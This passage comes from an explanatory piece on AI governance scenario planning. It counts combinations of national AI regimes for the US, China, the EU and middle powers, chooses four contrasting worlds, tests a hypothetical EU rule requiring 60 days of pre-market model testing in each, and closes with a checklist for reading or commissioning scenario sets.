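| At least one place isn't dependent | Someone must supply the models | 80 |
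| Neither the US nor China is dependent | Both already have leading developers | 36 |
| At most two places race | Advanced chips are scarce | 29 |
| The EU doesn't race | The AI Act already imposes binding duties | 22 |

The supply rule removes only the world in which everyone is dependent. Checking places in pairs could easily miss this case, because any two places can both be dependent if a third supplies them. If the US and China must have their own developers, each has two possible regimes and the two other places have three each, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations.

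Only three of the 81 combinations put all four places in the same regime. Two of those break the rules, because the four places can't all be dependent or all race. In the third, all four license their developers. The other 21 of the 22 remaining worlds are mixed.

These numbers depend on the rules, so a team should check how they change without the weaker ones. The EU might repeal its duties, and dropping that rule leaves 29 worlds. Dropping only the chip rule, as a team would if chips became plentiful, leaves 24.

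A rule that the US and China must both race if either does would remove 12 of the 22 worlds, including every world in which one superpower slows down alone. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Jedlička about how strongly competition forces countries to act alike, and a team that adopted this rule could no longer use the scenarios to explore that question.

Nobody can use 22 scenarios, so the team picks four that contrast strongly:

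| World | US | China | EU | Middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racers | Racing | Racing | Dependent | Dependent |
| American brake | Licensed | Racing | Licensed | Dependent |
| American sprint | Racing | Licensed | Dependent | Licensed |
| Licences everywhere | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |

Each possible pairing of American and Chinese regimes appears once, and any two worlds differ in at least two places. The team would still have to add details the regimes leave out, such as whose models a dependent place uses and whether the supplier might cut it off. Regimes can also change within a story. For example, American brake could turn into Licences everywhere if China introduced licences and the middle powers built a model together.

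### One testing rule in four worlds

Suppose the EU requires an approved laboratory to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before anyone can sell it in Europe, and each test takes 60 days.

In **Two racers**, every frontier model comes from abroad and no regulator has tested it, so European hospitals and banks would learn a lot from the results. But the 60-day wait would also put them at a serious disadvantage. If developers replace their models every six months, they would miss a third of each model's time at the frontier, while attackers elsewhere could use it from the first day. Some developers might skip Europe altogether. The rule wouldn't slow the race, and it wouldn't cover models that developers keep for their own research.

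In **American brake**, US regulators have already tested American models. The EU can accept their results and avoid most of the delay, so the rule mainly affects Chinese models. The rule could keep an untested Chinese service off the European market, but it couldn't stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese open-weight model.

In **American sprint**, the untested models are American, while China and the middle powers sell models that their own regulators have tested. If Brussels trusts those tests, European customers can buy the tested models at once and wait only for the American ones. Washington may call this a trade barrier and threaten to cut Europe off. The threat is weaker than in Two racers because Europe has other suppliers, but losing access would still hurt if the American models were much better.

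In **Licences everywhere**, a European test mostly repeats work that others have done. If all four places required their own 60-day test, one after another, a new model would take 240 days to reach every market.

The basic rule therefore has serious drawbacks in the Two racers world and is almost pointless in Licences everywhere. The EU could improve it by accepting foreign tests that meet its standards, which would help in every world except Two racers. It could also give hospitals, banks and other vetted defenders access to a model during the test, which would help most in Two racers. Even with both changes, the rule would do more to protect European users than to change the speed of AI development.

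A planner who used only scenarios in which every region follows the same path would probably have missed this. If every region raced, the EU would have its own frontier developers and could regulate them directly, so the rule would look more powerful than it is when the EU buys its models from abroad.

### A checklist for reading or commissioning a scenario set

- **Whose value is it?** For each score or axis, check whether it describes the world, an average or one country.
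- **Does your own country have settings?** At a minimum, look for its access to models, its rules and its level of AI use.
- **Can countries differ in more than one scenario?** Look beyond the one about fragmentation.
- **Who supplies the dependent countries?** The scenario should name the supplier and say what could make it stop.
- **Do countries that are behind always catch up?** Ask for at least one scenario in which they don't, with a reason.
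- **Why did the writers remove other combinations?** "Impossible" and "less interesting" are very different reasons.
- **Would separate values change the decision?** If they wouldn't change which policy comes out best, one value for the world is enough.
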